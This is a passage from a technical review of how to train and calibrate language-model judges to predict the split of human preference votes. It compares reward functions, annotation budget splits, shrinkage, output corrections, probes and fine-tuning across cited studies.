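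The log reward did much worse. On Qwen, its judge had a higher squared error than either SFT judge, despite training on ten times as many pairs. Only the Brier reward consistently outperformed SFT, although Li and colleagues state that reinforcement learning did so in general. They suggest that the log reward's heavy penalties made training unstable.

The advantage was also much smaller when measured against human judgments. On the PandaLM test set, the Brier-reward judges agreed with the majority of three experts on 73.2% of pairs for Gemma and 73.0% for Qwen, compared with 72.5% and 71.9% for the SFT judges with reasoning. Differences of about one point on 1,000 pairs could easily be chance. The larger and more varied training set clearly helped the judges predict Gemini's votes, but it is uncertain whether it helped them predict human preferences.

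### Why more pairs should help

There is a good theoretical reason to expect Li and colleagues to be right about variety. Suppose a simple linear model predicts p* from some features of a pair. Pairs with the same features can still differ in p*, for example because one response contains a joke that the features don't capture. Call the variance of these differences τ², and the average variance of a single vote σ². A label made from m votes then has a total variance of τ² + σ²/m around the model's best prediction. With N pairs, the error in what the model learns is proportional to

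(τ² + σ²/m)/N = (mτ² + σ²)/V,

where V = Nm is the total number of votes. For a fixed V, this is smallest at m = 1. Ten votes on the same pair share the same joke, while votes on ten different pairs don't.

If τ² is 0.02 and σ² is 0.16, the error with ten votes per pair is twice the error with one. If the features explain p* perfectly, τ² is zero and the two errors are equal. In this model, spreading the votes over more pairs never increases the error. A fine-tuned language model is far more complicated, but it also has to learn from pairs that differ in ways it doesn't fully capture.

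### What else differed

The theory supports the explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, first because the training objectives also differed. SFT used the token-level loss, which gives no credit for a number close to the target, while reinforcement learning used a reward based on squared error, the measure that the table reports. The results suggest that the objective has a large effect on the error. With the same pairs and votes, switching from the Brier reward to the log reward raised the squared error by 0.017 on Gemma and 0.030 on Qwen. The increase is nearly as large as the gap between SFT and the Brier reward on Gemma, and larger than that gap on Qwen.

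The judges' reasoning also came from different sources. The SFT judges either wrote no reasoning or learned to copy Gemini's rationales. The other judges wrote their own reasoning before they knew the vote, and training favored reasoning that led to accurate numbers. TRACT's results, described earlier, show that replacing a teacher's rationales with the judge's own can improve a judge without new labels.

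Reinforcement learning also used far more compute than SFT, although their annotation budgets were equal. With swapped copies, SFT made three passes through 10,000 examples, or 30,000 in total. Reinforcement learning had 100,000 examples and generated 32 answers to each, or 3.2 million in total. The judge trained on about 107 times as many answers and had to generate each one first.

Li and colleagues ran one partial control. They trained a Qwen judge with the Brier score reward on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. It used the same algorithm as the judge trained on 50,000 single votes and also learned from its own answers. It had better agreement and calibration than the untrained model but did worse than the judge with more pairs. This is the best evidence that the extra pairs themselves made a difference.

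The control doesn't rule out an effect of training time. One pass through 5,000 pairs is a tenth as long as one pass through 50,000, so the judge trained on 5,000 pairs may have done worse because it trained for less time. Li and colleagues don't say whether they made up the difference with extra passes. A fairer test would train that judge on the 5,000 pairs ten times, using a different one of each pair's ten votes on each pass. Both judges would then learn from 50,000 votes in the same number of steps, and only the number of distinct pairs would differ.

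A simpler control that takes less compute is also missing. Cross-entropy on the answer-token probabilities works with any number of votes and needs no generated answers. A developer could use it to train one judge on the 50,000 single votes and another on the 5,000 vote fractions, with the same number of updates. Because both judges would use the same loss and write no reasoning, comparing them would show directly how to divide the votes. If the first judge matched the squared error of 0.0764 on Gemma, there would also be little reason to use reinforcement learning and generate 3.2 million answers.

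### The opposite result with classifiers

An earlier experiment on language classifiers seems to contradict Li and colleagues. Zhang, Gong and Choi (*Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, 2021) kept the total number of labels fixed and moved some of them onto a small set of items. With a budget of 150,000 labels, for example, one classifier trained on 150,000 inference items with one label each, and another on 145,000 such items plus 500 with ten labels each. They tested the classifiers on other ChaosNLI items, 500 from the SNLI part and 500 from the MNLI part, and compared the predictions with the 100 human votes on each item.

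| Total labels | Test items | KL, single labels only | KL, both kinds shuffled together | KL, single labels first, then ten-label items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | SNLI | 0.548 | 0.355 | 0.227 |
| 150,000 | MNLI | 0.572 | 0.370 | 0.216 |
| 15,000 | SNLI | 0.569 | 0.438 | 0.285 |
| 15,000 | MNLI | 0.686 | 0.393 | 0.258 |
| 6,000 | SNLI | 0.556 | 0.502 | 0.496 |
| 6,000 | MNLI | 0.753 | 0.422 | 0.414 |

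The 500 items with ten labels each helped at every budget. With a budget of 150,000 labels, a short second stage of training on these items cut the KL divergence by more than half, although their labels made up only 3% of the total. Giving these items five or twenty labels instead of ten made no meaningful difference.

However, the comparison changes more than the number of labels. The ten-label items and the test items both came from ChaosNLI, whose items are unusually divisive, while the single labels came from the ordinary SNLI and MNLI training sets. A classifier trained only on ordinary items will predict too much agreement on the test set, and 500 ChaosNLI items can correct this even if each label is noisy. This isn't the whole explanation. In a related experiment, temperature scaling, adjusted to match the average uncertainty of the human votes, reduced the KL divergence on MNLI only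 from 0.799 to 0.324, while the second stage of training reduced it to 0.180.

Zhang, Gong and Choi also ran a small comparison with no mixing. On SNLI, 500 items with two labels each gave a KL divergence of 0.453, against 0.467 for 1,000 items with one label. The standard deviation between training runs was as high as 0.02 in their experiments, so this difference may be noise. They point out that models benefit from diverse examples, and don't claim that several labels per item are always better.

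Their results and those of Li and colleagues are compatible if the best split puts most of the budget into new pairs and a small part into repeated votes on pairs similar to those the judge will see. The judge can then learn from many prompts first, and the second stage can correct its confidence.

### Evidence from related tasks

Other recent work mostly favors spreading labels over more examples, though none of it concerns judges. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compared ways of labeling data for search models. Under a fixed budget, labeling one relevant passage for every query gave better rankings of the top results than labeling two to four passages for fewer queries. The extra labels identify additional correct passages rather than repeat votes on one question, but the result shows the value of varied prompts.

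Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured how quickly the value of repeated votes falls. They predicted one annotator's label from the labels that others had given the same item, using three datasets of emotions in conversations. The first label reduced the prediction error (negative log-likelihood) by 0.583, 0.578 and 0.180 on the three datasets. The second reduced it by 0.221, 0.184 and 0.069, about a third as much. These figures describe how well votes predict another vote on the same item, so they don't measure how much a judge would learn about new items.

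The size of the budget may also matter. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) fine-tuned language models on weak labels that cost $0.10 each and high-quality labels that cost $1 each. Buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best between $64 and $1,024, and buying only high-quality labels worked best above that.

The result doesn't directly apply to the choice between one vote and ten, even though the price ratio is the same. Weak labels can be wrong in the same way on many items. Single votes from a random sample of people don't have this problem, so a judge can keep improving with more of them.

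### What a new pair costs

Equal numbers of votes don't always cost the same. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) tried to use fewer annotators by asking each one for more information. For each small image, annotators gave probabilities for the one or two most likely categories and marked the categories they considered impossible. Classifiers trained on about six of these detailed answers per image performed about as well as classifiers trained on about 51 ordinary labels.

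The saving disappears when measured in time. A detailed answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for an ordinary label. Six detailed answers therefore took 192 seconds per image, while 51 ordinary labels took 92. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage is unclear when time is taken into account.

The calculation could be different for pairs of chatbot responses. If reading a prompt and two long responses takes two minutes, asking the annotator for a probability as well as a vote might make the task only a quarter longer. But every new annotator has to read the whole pair, so a second vote on an old pair takes about as long as a first vote on a new one, and repeated votes save money only if new pairs are expensive to obtain.

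Survey statisticians have a standard rule for this kind of problem, known as two-stage sampling. Suppose each new pair costs c_pair before anyone votes on it, and each vote costs c_vote. With N pairs and m votes on each, the total cost is

C = N(c_pair + m·c_vote).

The goal is to estimate an average, such as the share of votes that one model's responses win. Let S_b² be the variance of p* between pairs and S_w² the average variance of a single vote within a pair, p*(1 − p*). The variance of the estimated average is

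(S_b² + S_w²/m)/N.

Replacing N with C/(c_pair + m·c_vote) gives

(S_b² + S_w²/m)(c_pair + m·c_vote)/C.

When we multiply this out, only two terms depend on m. One is m·S_b²·c_vote, which grows with m, and the other is S_w²·c_pair/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of votes is

m = √[(c_pair/c_vote) × (S_w²/S_b²)].

As an example, suppose a new pair costs $2, because someone has to write the prompt and check it for private information, and a vote costs $0.50. If p* averages 0.5 and the within-pair variance is 0.16, the between-pair variance is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The formula gives √(4 × 1.78) = 2.7, or about three votes. With a budget of $10,000, the options compare as follows:

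| Votes per pair | Cost per pair, with votes | Pairs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | 4,000 | 0.0079 |
| 3 | $3.50 | 2,857 | 0.0071 |
| 5 | $4.50 | 2,222 | 0.0074 |
| 10 | $7.00 | 1,428 | 0.0086 |

The differences are small, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough. With these variances, ten votes per pair would be the best choice only if a new pair cost about 56 times as much as a vote. Li and colleagues took their pairs from an existing collection, so a new pair cost almost nothing and the formula gives one vote per pair.

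*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar rule for how often to add an expensive rating to a cheap one. This rule also depends on a ratio of costs and a ratio of errors.

The formula is only a guide for training a judge. It minimizes the error of a single average, so it treats differences between pairs as noise, but a judge has to learn those differences. A new pair can also teach the judge about a kind of prompt it hasn't seen. This favors more pairs than the formula gives. But a judge trained many times on pairs with one vote each may memorize those votes, which favors more votes per pair. Each additional pair also adds to the cost of training, especially if the judge has to write 32 answers to it. A developer can include this cost in c_pair, but a small pilot with two or three splits would be more reliable than the formula.

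### When several votes per pair are worth it

The case for repeated votes is strongest for the test set, but it depends on what the test is for. If the goal is to rank systems, more items are usually better than more votes per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per item than with two ratings per item on half as many items. This fits the formula, under which one vote per item is best when a new item costs nothing.

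If the goal is to measure how well a judge predicts the split, the test pairs need more votes. The corrected squared error requires at least two votes per pair, and additional votes make its correction less noisy. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between two models on seven datasets. With the total number of responses fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could make the result more reproducible than collecting fewer.

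The best number of raters per item also rises when the simulation accounts for the same person rating many items. For one error measure, Pandita and colleagues found that it rose from 40 to 100 on the DICES conversations and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. Few projects can afford that many votes for every pair, but a test set is small. With a budget of 50,000 votes, a developer could spend 10,000 on ten votes for each of 1,000 test pairs and use the other 40,000 to label 40,000 training pairs once each.

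Repeated votes also make sense when prompts are scarce. A company building a legal assistant may have only 800 real client questions. It can create more pairs by generating extra responses to each question, since five responses make ten pairs. But these pairs share a question and many of their responses, so each one adds less information than a pair from a new question. Once more pairs add little, extra votes are the main way to learn more from the questions the company has.

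Some developers can train a judge only through a service that accepts text examples and returns text. They can't use a custom reward or read token probabilities, so the judge has to learn to write the fraction as a number, which requires several votes per pair. For these developers, it is better to buy ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs, even if single votes would be more efficient with another training method.

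## Getting more from few votes

Many projects have far fewer than 50,000 votes. A company may have three votes on each of 300 pairs and no money for more. The options below range from adding two constants to a formula, which costs nothing, to asking annotators for written reasons, which takes extra time on every pair.

### Shrinking small counts

With three votes, a unanimous pair gets a vote fraction of 1, although one in four evenly divided pairs also looks unanimous. The cheapest remedy is to add a few imaginary votes, a for B and b for A, before computing the fraction:

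(k + a)/(m + a + b).

With a = b = 1, three votes out of three become 4/5 = 0.8, while thirty out of thirty become 31/32 = 0.97. The constants affect the estimate less as the number of votes grows.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If p* varies between pairs according to a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the formula gives the average p* of all pairs with the same votes. The fractions shrink towards a/(a + b), which should be 0.5 if the data contain both orders of every pair. The sum a + b sets how strongly they shrink, and its best value is S_w²/S_b², the ratio of the within-pair to the between-pair variance from the previous section. With the variances there, 0.16 and 0.09, the sum is 1.8, so a = b = 1 is about right. If people agree on most pairs, the ratio is smaller and the fractions need less shrinking. Lyu and colleagues instead set the strength with a leave-one-out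 test on validation data.

Kohli tested this kind of smoothing on the three-option inference items, dividing the imaginary votes equally among the options:

| Real votes per item | Imaginary votes in total | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.552 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.159 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.209 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.594 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.137 | 0.617 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.145 | 0.608 |
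| 100 | 0 | 0.136 | 0.640 |

With ten real votes per item, adding one imaginary vote closed 99% of the gap in KL divergence between using majority labels and using all 100 votes. Kohli attributes this to small samples often having no votes for an option that some people would choose, which KL divergence penalizes heavily. The imaginary vote did not clearly improve the ranking of contested items, since the rise in entropy correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). With three real votes per item, adding one imaginary vote made little difference to KL divergence, and adding three made it much worse.

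Heavy smoothing does damage because a judge trained on shrunk fractions learns their average, (m·p* + a)/(m + a + b), instead of p*. For p* = 0.9, three votes and a = b = 1, that average is 0.74. Shrinking brings the typical label closer to p*, but it moves all the labels of lopsided pairs in the same direction, so the errors no longer cancel over many pairs. When every pair has the same number of votes, shrinking towards 0.5 is equivalent to label smoothing applied to the vote fraction. It also keeps the pairs in the same order, from most lopsided to most even, so it adds no information about which ones divide people. For training on pairs, one imaginary vote in total (a = b = 0.5) is safer than two.

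Shrinking is more useful when somebody has to act on a single pair, for example to decide whether it needs a human reviewer. The judge's own prediction q is then a better starting point than 0.5. If the corrected squared error shows that the judge is about as accurate as n votes, and its errors are unrelated to the errors in the votes, the best combination is

(k + nq)/(m + n).

With three votes out of three, q = 0.6 and n = 7, this gives 0.72. The vote fractions in a test set should be left unshrunk, because the corrected squared error assumes unshrunk votes.

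### Correcting the judge's output

The option that needs the next fewest votes is to keep the judge's weights fixed and fit a function that maps its output to vote fractions. The function has only a few parameters, so fitting it takes far fewer votes than fine-tuning.

The simplest version works even with a judge that returns only a letter. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) fits a linear map from the judge's labels to people's labels, and according to Lyu and colleagues it needed only 100 items. For a choice between A and B, the map consists of B's average vote share when the judge picks A and its average share when the judge picks B. If these are 0.30 and 0.75, the map predicts 0.75 for every pair where the judge picks B, so it can't distinguish between pairs with the same verdict.

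Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use the judge's probabilities, which contain more information. Their method, Bridge, assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying preference, but that the judge gives too much or too little weight to features such as length. With two options, the probability that a person prefers B is

1 / (1 + e^(c − (d − γx)/β)).

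Here d is the log-odds of the judge's probability for B, and x is the difference between the responses in some feature. The developer fits β, c and γ to human votes. β works like the temperature in temperature scaling, c corrects a general lean towards A or B, and γ corrects the weight the judge gives the feature. If d = 1, the judge gives B a probability of 0.73. With β = 2, c = 0 and no feature, the corrected probability is 0.62. If B is one unit longer and γ is −1, meaning that the judge gives length less weight than people do, the corrected probability rises to 0.73. For longer scales, or when annotators can choose a tie, Bridge fits a cutoff between each pair of adjacent answers.

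Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on BigGen Bench, a set of responses that people graded on a five-point scale, and on 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They fitted it without features on 20 to 320 human labels. Averaged over the judges, Bridge's corrected probabilities had lower cross-entropy, lower calibration error and higher accuracy than the judges' raw ones on both datasets. Bridge also matched or beat an ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities.

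The Chatbot Arena result is especially relevant because each pair of chatbot responses has one recorded preference. It shows that a developer can improve a judge's probabilities without repeated votes, but how close those probabilities came to p* can't be measured from single votes. Neither of the study's two main baselines was temperature scaling, so most of the gain may come from β alone.

With more data, Maia Polo and colleagues also estimated feature weights. On Chatbot Arena, all six judges rewarded length and creative, engaging writing less than people did, and bold text more. Adding features can improve the predictions, but the largest gains came without them, so a project with a few hundred votes can leave them out at first.

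NAPHA, a method that Steindl and colleagues published in 2026, allows a more complicated correction. It divides the items into three equal groups by the entropy of the judge's prediction and trains a small neural network for each group, so the correction for confident predictions can differ from the one for uncertain predictions. The original method uses probabilities that a model writes as text. Lyu and colleagues rebuilt it with answer-token probabilities and compared it with other corrections by Jensen–Shannon distance, using all the training data of each benchmark:

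| Correction | Average of 14 benchmarks | HelpSteer3 code pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| NAPHA, from probabilities | 0.449 | 0.600 |
| One network for all items | 0.416 | 0.601 |
| NAPHA, from log-probabilities | 0.396 | 0.582 |
| Linear map | 0.393 | 0.601 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 0.576 |

NAPHA clearly improved on the uncorrected judge, but the simpler Dirichlet calibration did better. Logarithms probably helped because they separate probabilities such as 0.01 and 0.0001, which are otherwise almost identical inputs to a small network. NAPHA's disadvantage is likely to be larger when labels are scarce, since 300 pairs leave only 100 for each network. The comparison doesn't show how well NAPHA works on written probabilities, which it was designed for.

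A judge that reasons before it answers needs a different method, because its answer-token probability reflects only one line of reasoning. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) run the judge several times on each pair, count its verdicts for A, B and a tie, and fit a Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, a standard model of paired comparisons with ties, to the counts. In this model, the probabilities of A, B and a tie are proportional to e^(−s), e^s and ν, where s is the strength of the preference for B and ν reflects how common ties are.

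Suppose a judge model gives ten judgments on each of two pairs. On the first, six favour B, two favour A and two are ties. On the second, three favour B, one favours A and six are ties. B wins three quarters of the decided verdicts both times, but the second pair is much closer to a tie. A small set of labelled examples determines how the method weighs the margin against the ties. Dadkhahi and colleagues report that it gives more reliable judgments than ordinary voting in machine translation and on benchmarks for reward models. They tested the final choice between A, B and a tie, not the split among annotators. The method needs few labels but many judgments per pair every time somebody uses the judge.

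The judge's written reasons can also help correct its score. *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026) trains small regression models on both the reasons and the original score.

Even simple corrections need a minimum number of labels. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) rescaled judges' scores with a fitted line and repeated the fit on 500 random samples of human-rated items. With fewer than about 40 items, the 95% interval for the result included zero, so the correction was unreliable. Random error alone could explain this. If B wins about half the votes overall, the estimate of that share has a standard error of 8 percentage points with 40 single votes and 3 points with 320 votes.

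A developer can also put a few dozen rated items in the judge's prompt as examples. This worked better than rescaling in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* but performed poorly in Maia Polo and colleagues' experiments, so a developer would have to test it on other votes before relying on it.

### Training a small component on a frozen judge

A correction to the output can use only what the judge reveals in its answer. The judge's hidden states may contain more. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, read them with a probe, a small classifier that leaves the judge's weights unchanged:

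1. The judge reads the pair in both orders.
2. At every layer, the method applies the model's own output step to the hidden state, which gives the verdict the judge would reach if it stopped there.
3. The method averages these early verdicts over the two orders to reduce position bias.
4. A logistic regression combines them into one prediction.

For Mistral-Small-24B, a model with 40 layers, the probe has 41 numbers to fit. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared it with full fine-tuning, which changes all 23.6 billion weights. Both used the same 3,349 human labels and the same 590 test pairs:

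| Test pairs | Untouched judge | Full fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.787 | 0.818 | 0.893 |
| JudgeBench | 0.548 | 0.495 | 0.570 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.716 | 0.569 | 0.707 |
| All 590 | 0.700 | 0.659 | 0.753 |

The probe raised accuracy by about five points, and fine-tuning lowered it by four. The loss came mainly from the safety pairs. Without them, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.690 to 0.715. Mukherjee and Sitaram used a standard recipe without tuning its settings, and they say a well-tuned run might avoid the drop.

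In their own tests with only 256 labels, across four judges and three benchmarks, LoRA averaged 0.724 accuracy, compared with 0.634 for the probe and 0.550 for the raw verdicts. A small number of labels therefore doesn't rule out fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning with default settings seems riskier, so LoRA is worth trying first.

The probe's advantage also depends on the data. It was largest on sets where response length predicts the label, such as LLMBar, where the worse response was deliberately made to look better. On Chatbot Arena, the raw verdicts of 50 judges had an average accuracy of 0.566. Averaging over both orders raised it to 0.616 without any labels, and the probe reached only 0.623. On HH-RLHF, another preference dataset, the probe did worse than averaging, at 0.563 against 0.582.

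Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest training a classifier that uses only response lengths as a quick test before building a probe. If it predicts the human label at least 75% of the time, a probe is probably worthwhile. Across eight benchmarks, the classifier's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the probe's gain over the raw verdict. The threshold comes from the same eight benchmarks, so it is only a rough guide.

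All these figures measure how often the judge picks the winner. A logistic regression also outputs a probability, and a developer could train it on vote fractions with cross-entropy, but Mukherjee and Sitaram did not test whether it predicts how votes split.

Lyu and colleagues did measure splits with small training sets. They compared Dirichlet calibration, steering and LoRA fine-tuning on three benchmarks with three to five votes per item. The table gives the average proper score on individual votes, for which lower is better:

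| Benchmark | Training items | Untrained | Dirichlet | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK (graded responses) | 100 | 0.960 | 0.557 | 0.566 | 0.575 |
| SummEval coherence | 100 | 1.095 | 0.611 | 0.576 | 0.602 |
| DynaSent (sentiment of sentences) | 100 | 0.728 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
| DynaSent | 1,000 | 0.728 | 0.491 | 0.482 | 0.451 |

With 100 items, all three methods achieved most of the available improvement, and none was best on every benchmark. With 1,000 items, fine-tuning was clearly ahead on the one benchmark tested. Dirichlet calibration gains little from extra labels. With 100 items, it was already within 0.011 of its score with the full training data on all three benchmarks.

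The figures for steering and fine-tuning are somewhat optimistic. Both methods used the full validation sets, with 320 to 3,707 additional labelled items, to decide when to stop training. The settings for Dirichlet calibration came from cross-validation within the 100 training items. Dirichlet calibration should therefore compare better in a project with only 100 labelled items in total than it does here.

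Collecting a few labels for the task at hand works better than borrowing them from another dataset, because neither steering nor fine-tuning transferred well between benchmarks. Steering did transfer between some closely related tasks. When trained on the fluency of SummEval's summaries, it scored 0.201 on their consistency, almost as good as the 0.199 from training on consistency itself (lower is better). But steering trained on HelpSteer2 made the judge worse on several SummEval criteria. Probes also transferred poorly, and one trained on LLMBar lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.29.

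### Asking annotators for their reasons

Annotators can also provide more information per vote by explaining their choices. Suppose two of three annotators prefer the response that refers a user with a rash to an allergist, and the third prefers the list of home remedies. If the third writes that the referral doesn't answer the question, many users would probably agree. If the explanation shows that the annotator misread the prompt, the vote is little evidence of what other people prefer. The votes are two to one in both cases, but the explanations suggest different values of p*.

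In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave language models a few expert labels and explanations for each natural language inference item and had the models estimate the distribution of human judgments. The explanations brought the estimates closer to the human votes. Training smaller classifiers on the estimates gave less consistent results, since estimates about equally close to the human votes could produce quite different classifiers.

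When annotators compare pairs of chatbot responses, the time they spend writing explanations could go to extra votes instead. If reading and voting takes two minutes and writing a reason takes one more, three explanations take as much time as one and a half votes. Adding those votes to the original three would reduce the standard error for an evenly divided pair from 0.29 to about 0.24. A developer could collect ten votes on each of a few dozen pairs and check whether three votes with explanations come closer to the ten-vote result than four or five votes without them. This check matters because the final estimate comes from a language model, which can be wrong about people in the same ways as simulated votes.

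### Choosing a method

The table lists the method to try first for each amount of data. It assumes the developer can read the judge's answer-token probabilities and has already averaged them over both orders. If the judge returns only a letter, the two-number map can replace the slope and offset. Between 300 and 1,000 pairs, the best method is uncertain, so it makes sense to try both an output correction and LoRA.

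| Pairs with votes | Votes per pair | First choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | Any | Don't fit a correction | Evidence from graded ratings (*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*), inference for pairs |
| 40 to 300 | 1 | Fit a slope and an offset to the judge's log-odds | Evidence from Chatbot Arena (Maia Polo and colleagues) |
| 40 to 300 | 2 to 5 | Fit the same correction to all votes | Evidence from single texts for similar corrections (Lyu and colleagues), inference for pairs |
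| 40 to 300 | About 10 | Fit the same correction and keep some pairs for testing | Inference |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 1 | Train LoRA on the votes with cross-entropy | Inference |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 2 to 5 | Train LoRA on the vote fractions | Evidence from DynaSent and from HelpSteer3 pairs (Lyu and colleagues) |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | About 10 | Do the same, with one imaginary vote per pair | Evidence from a classifier (Kohli), inference for judges |
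| About 50,000 | 1 | Use reinforcement learning with the Brier reward | Evidence for Gemini's votes (Li and colleagues), inference for human splits |
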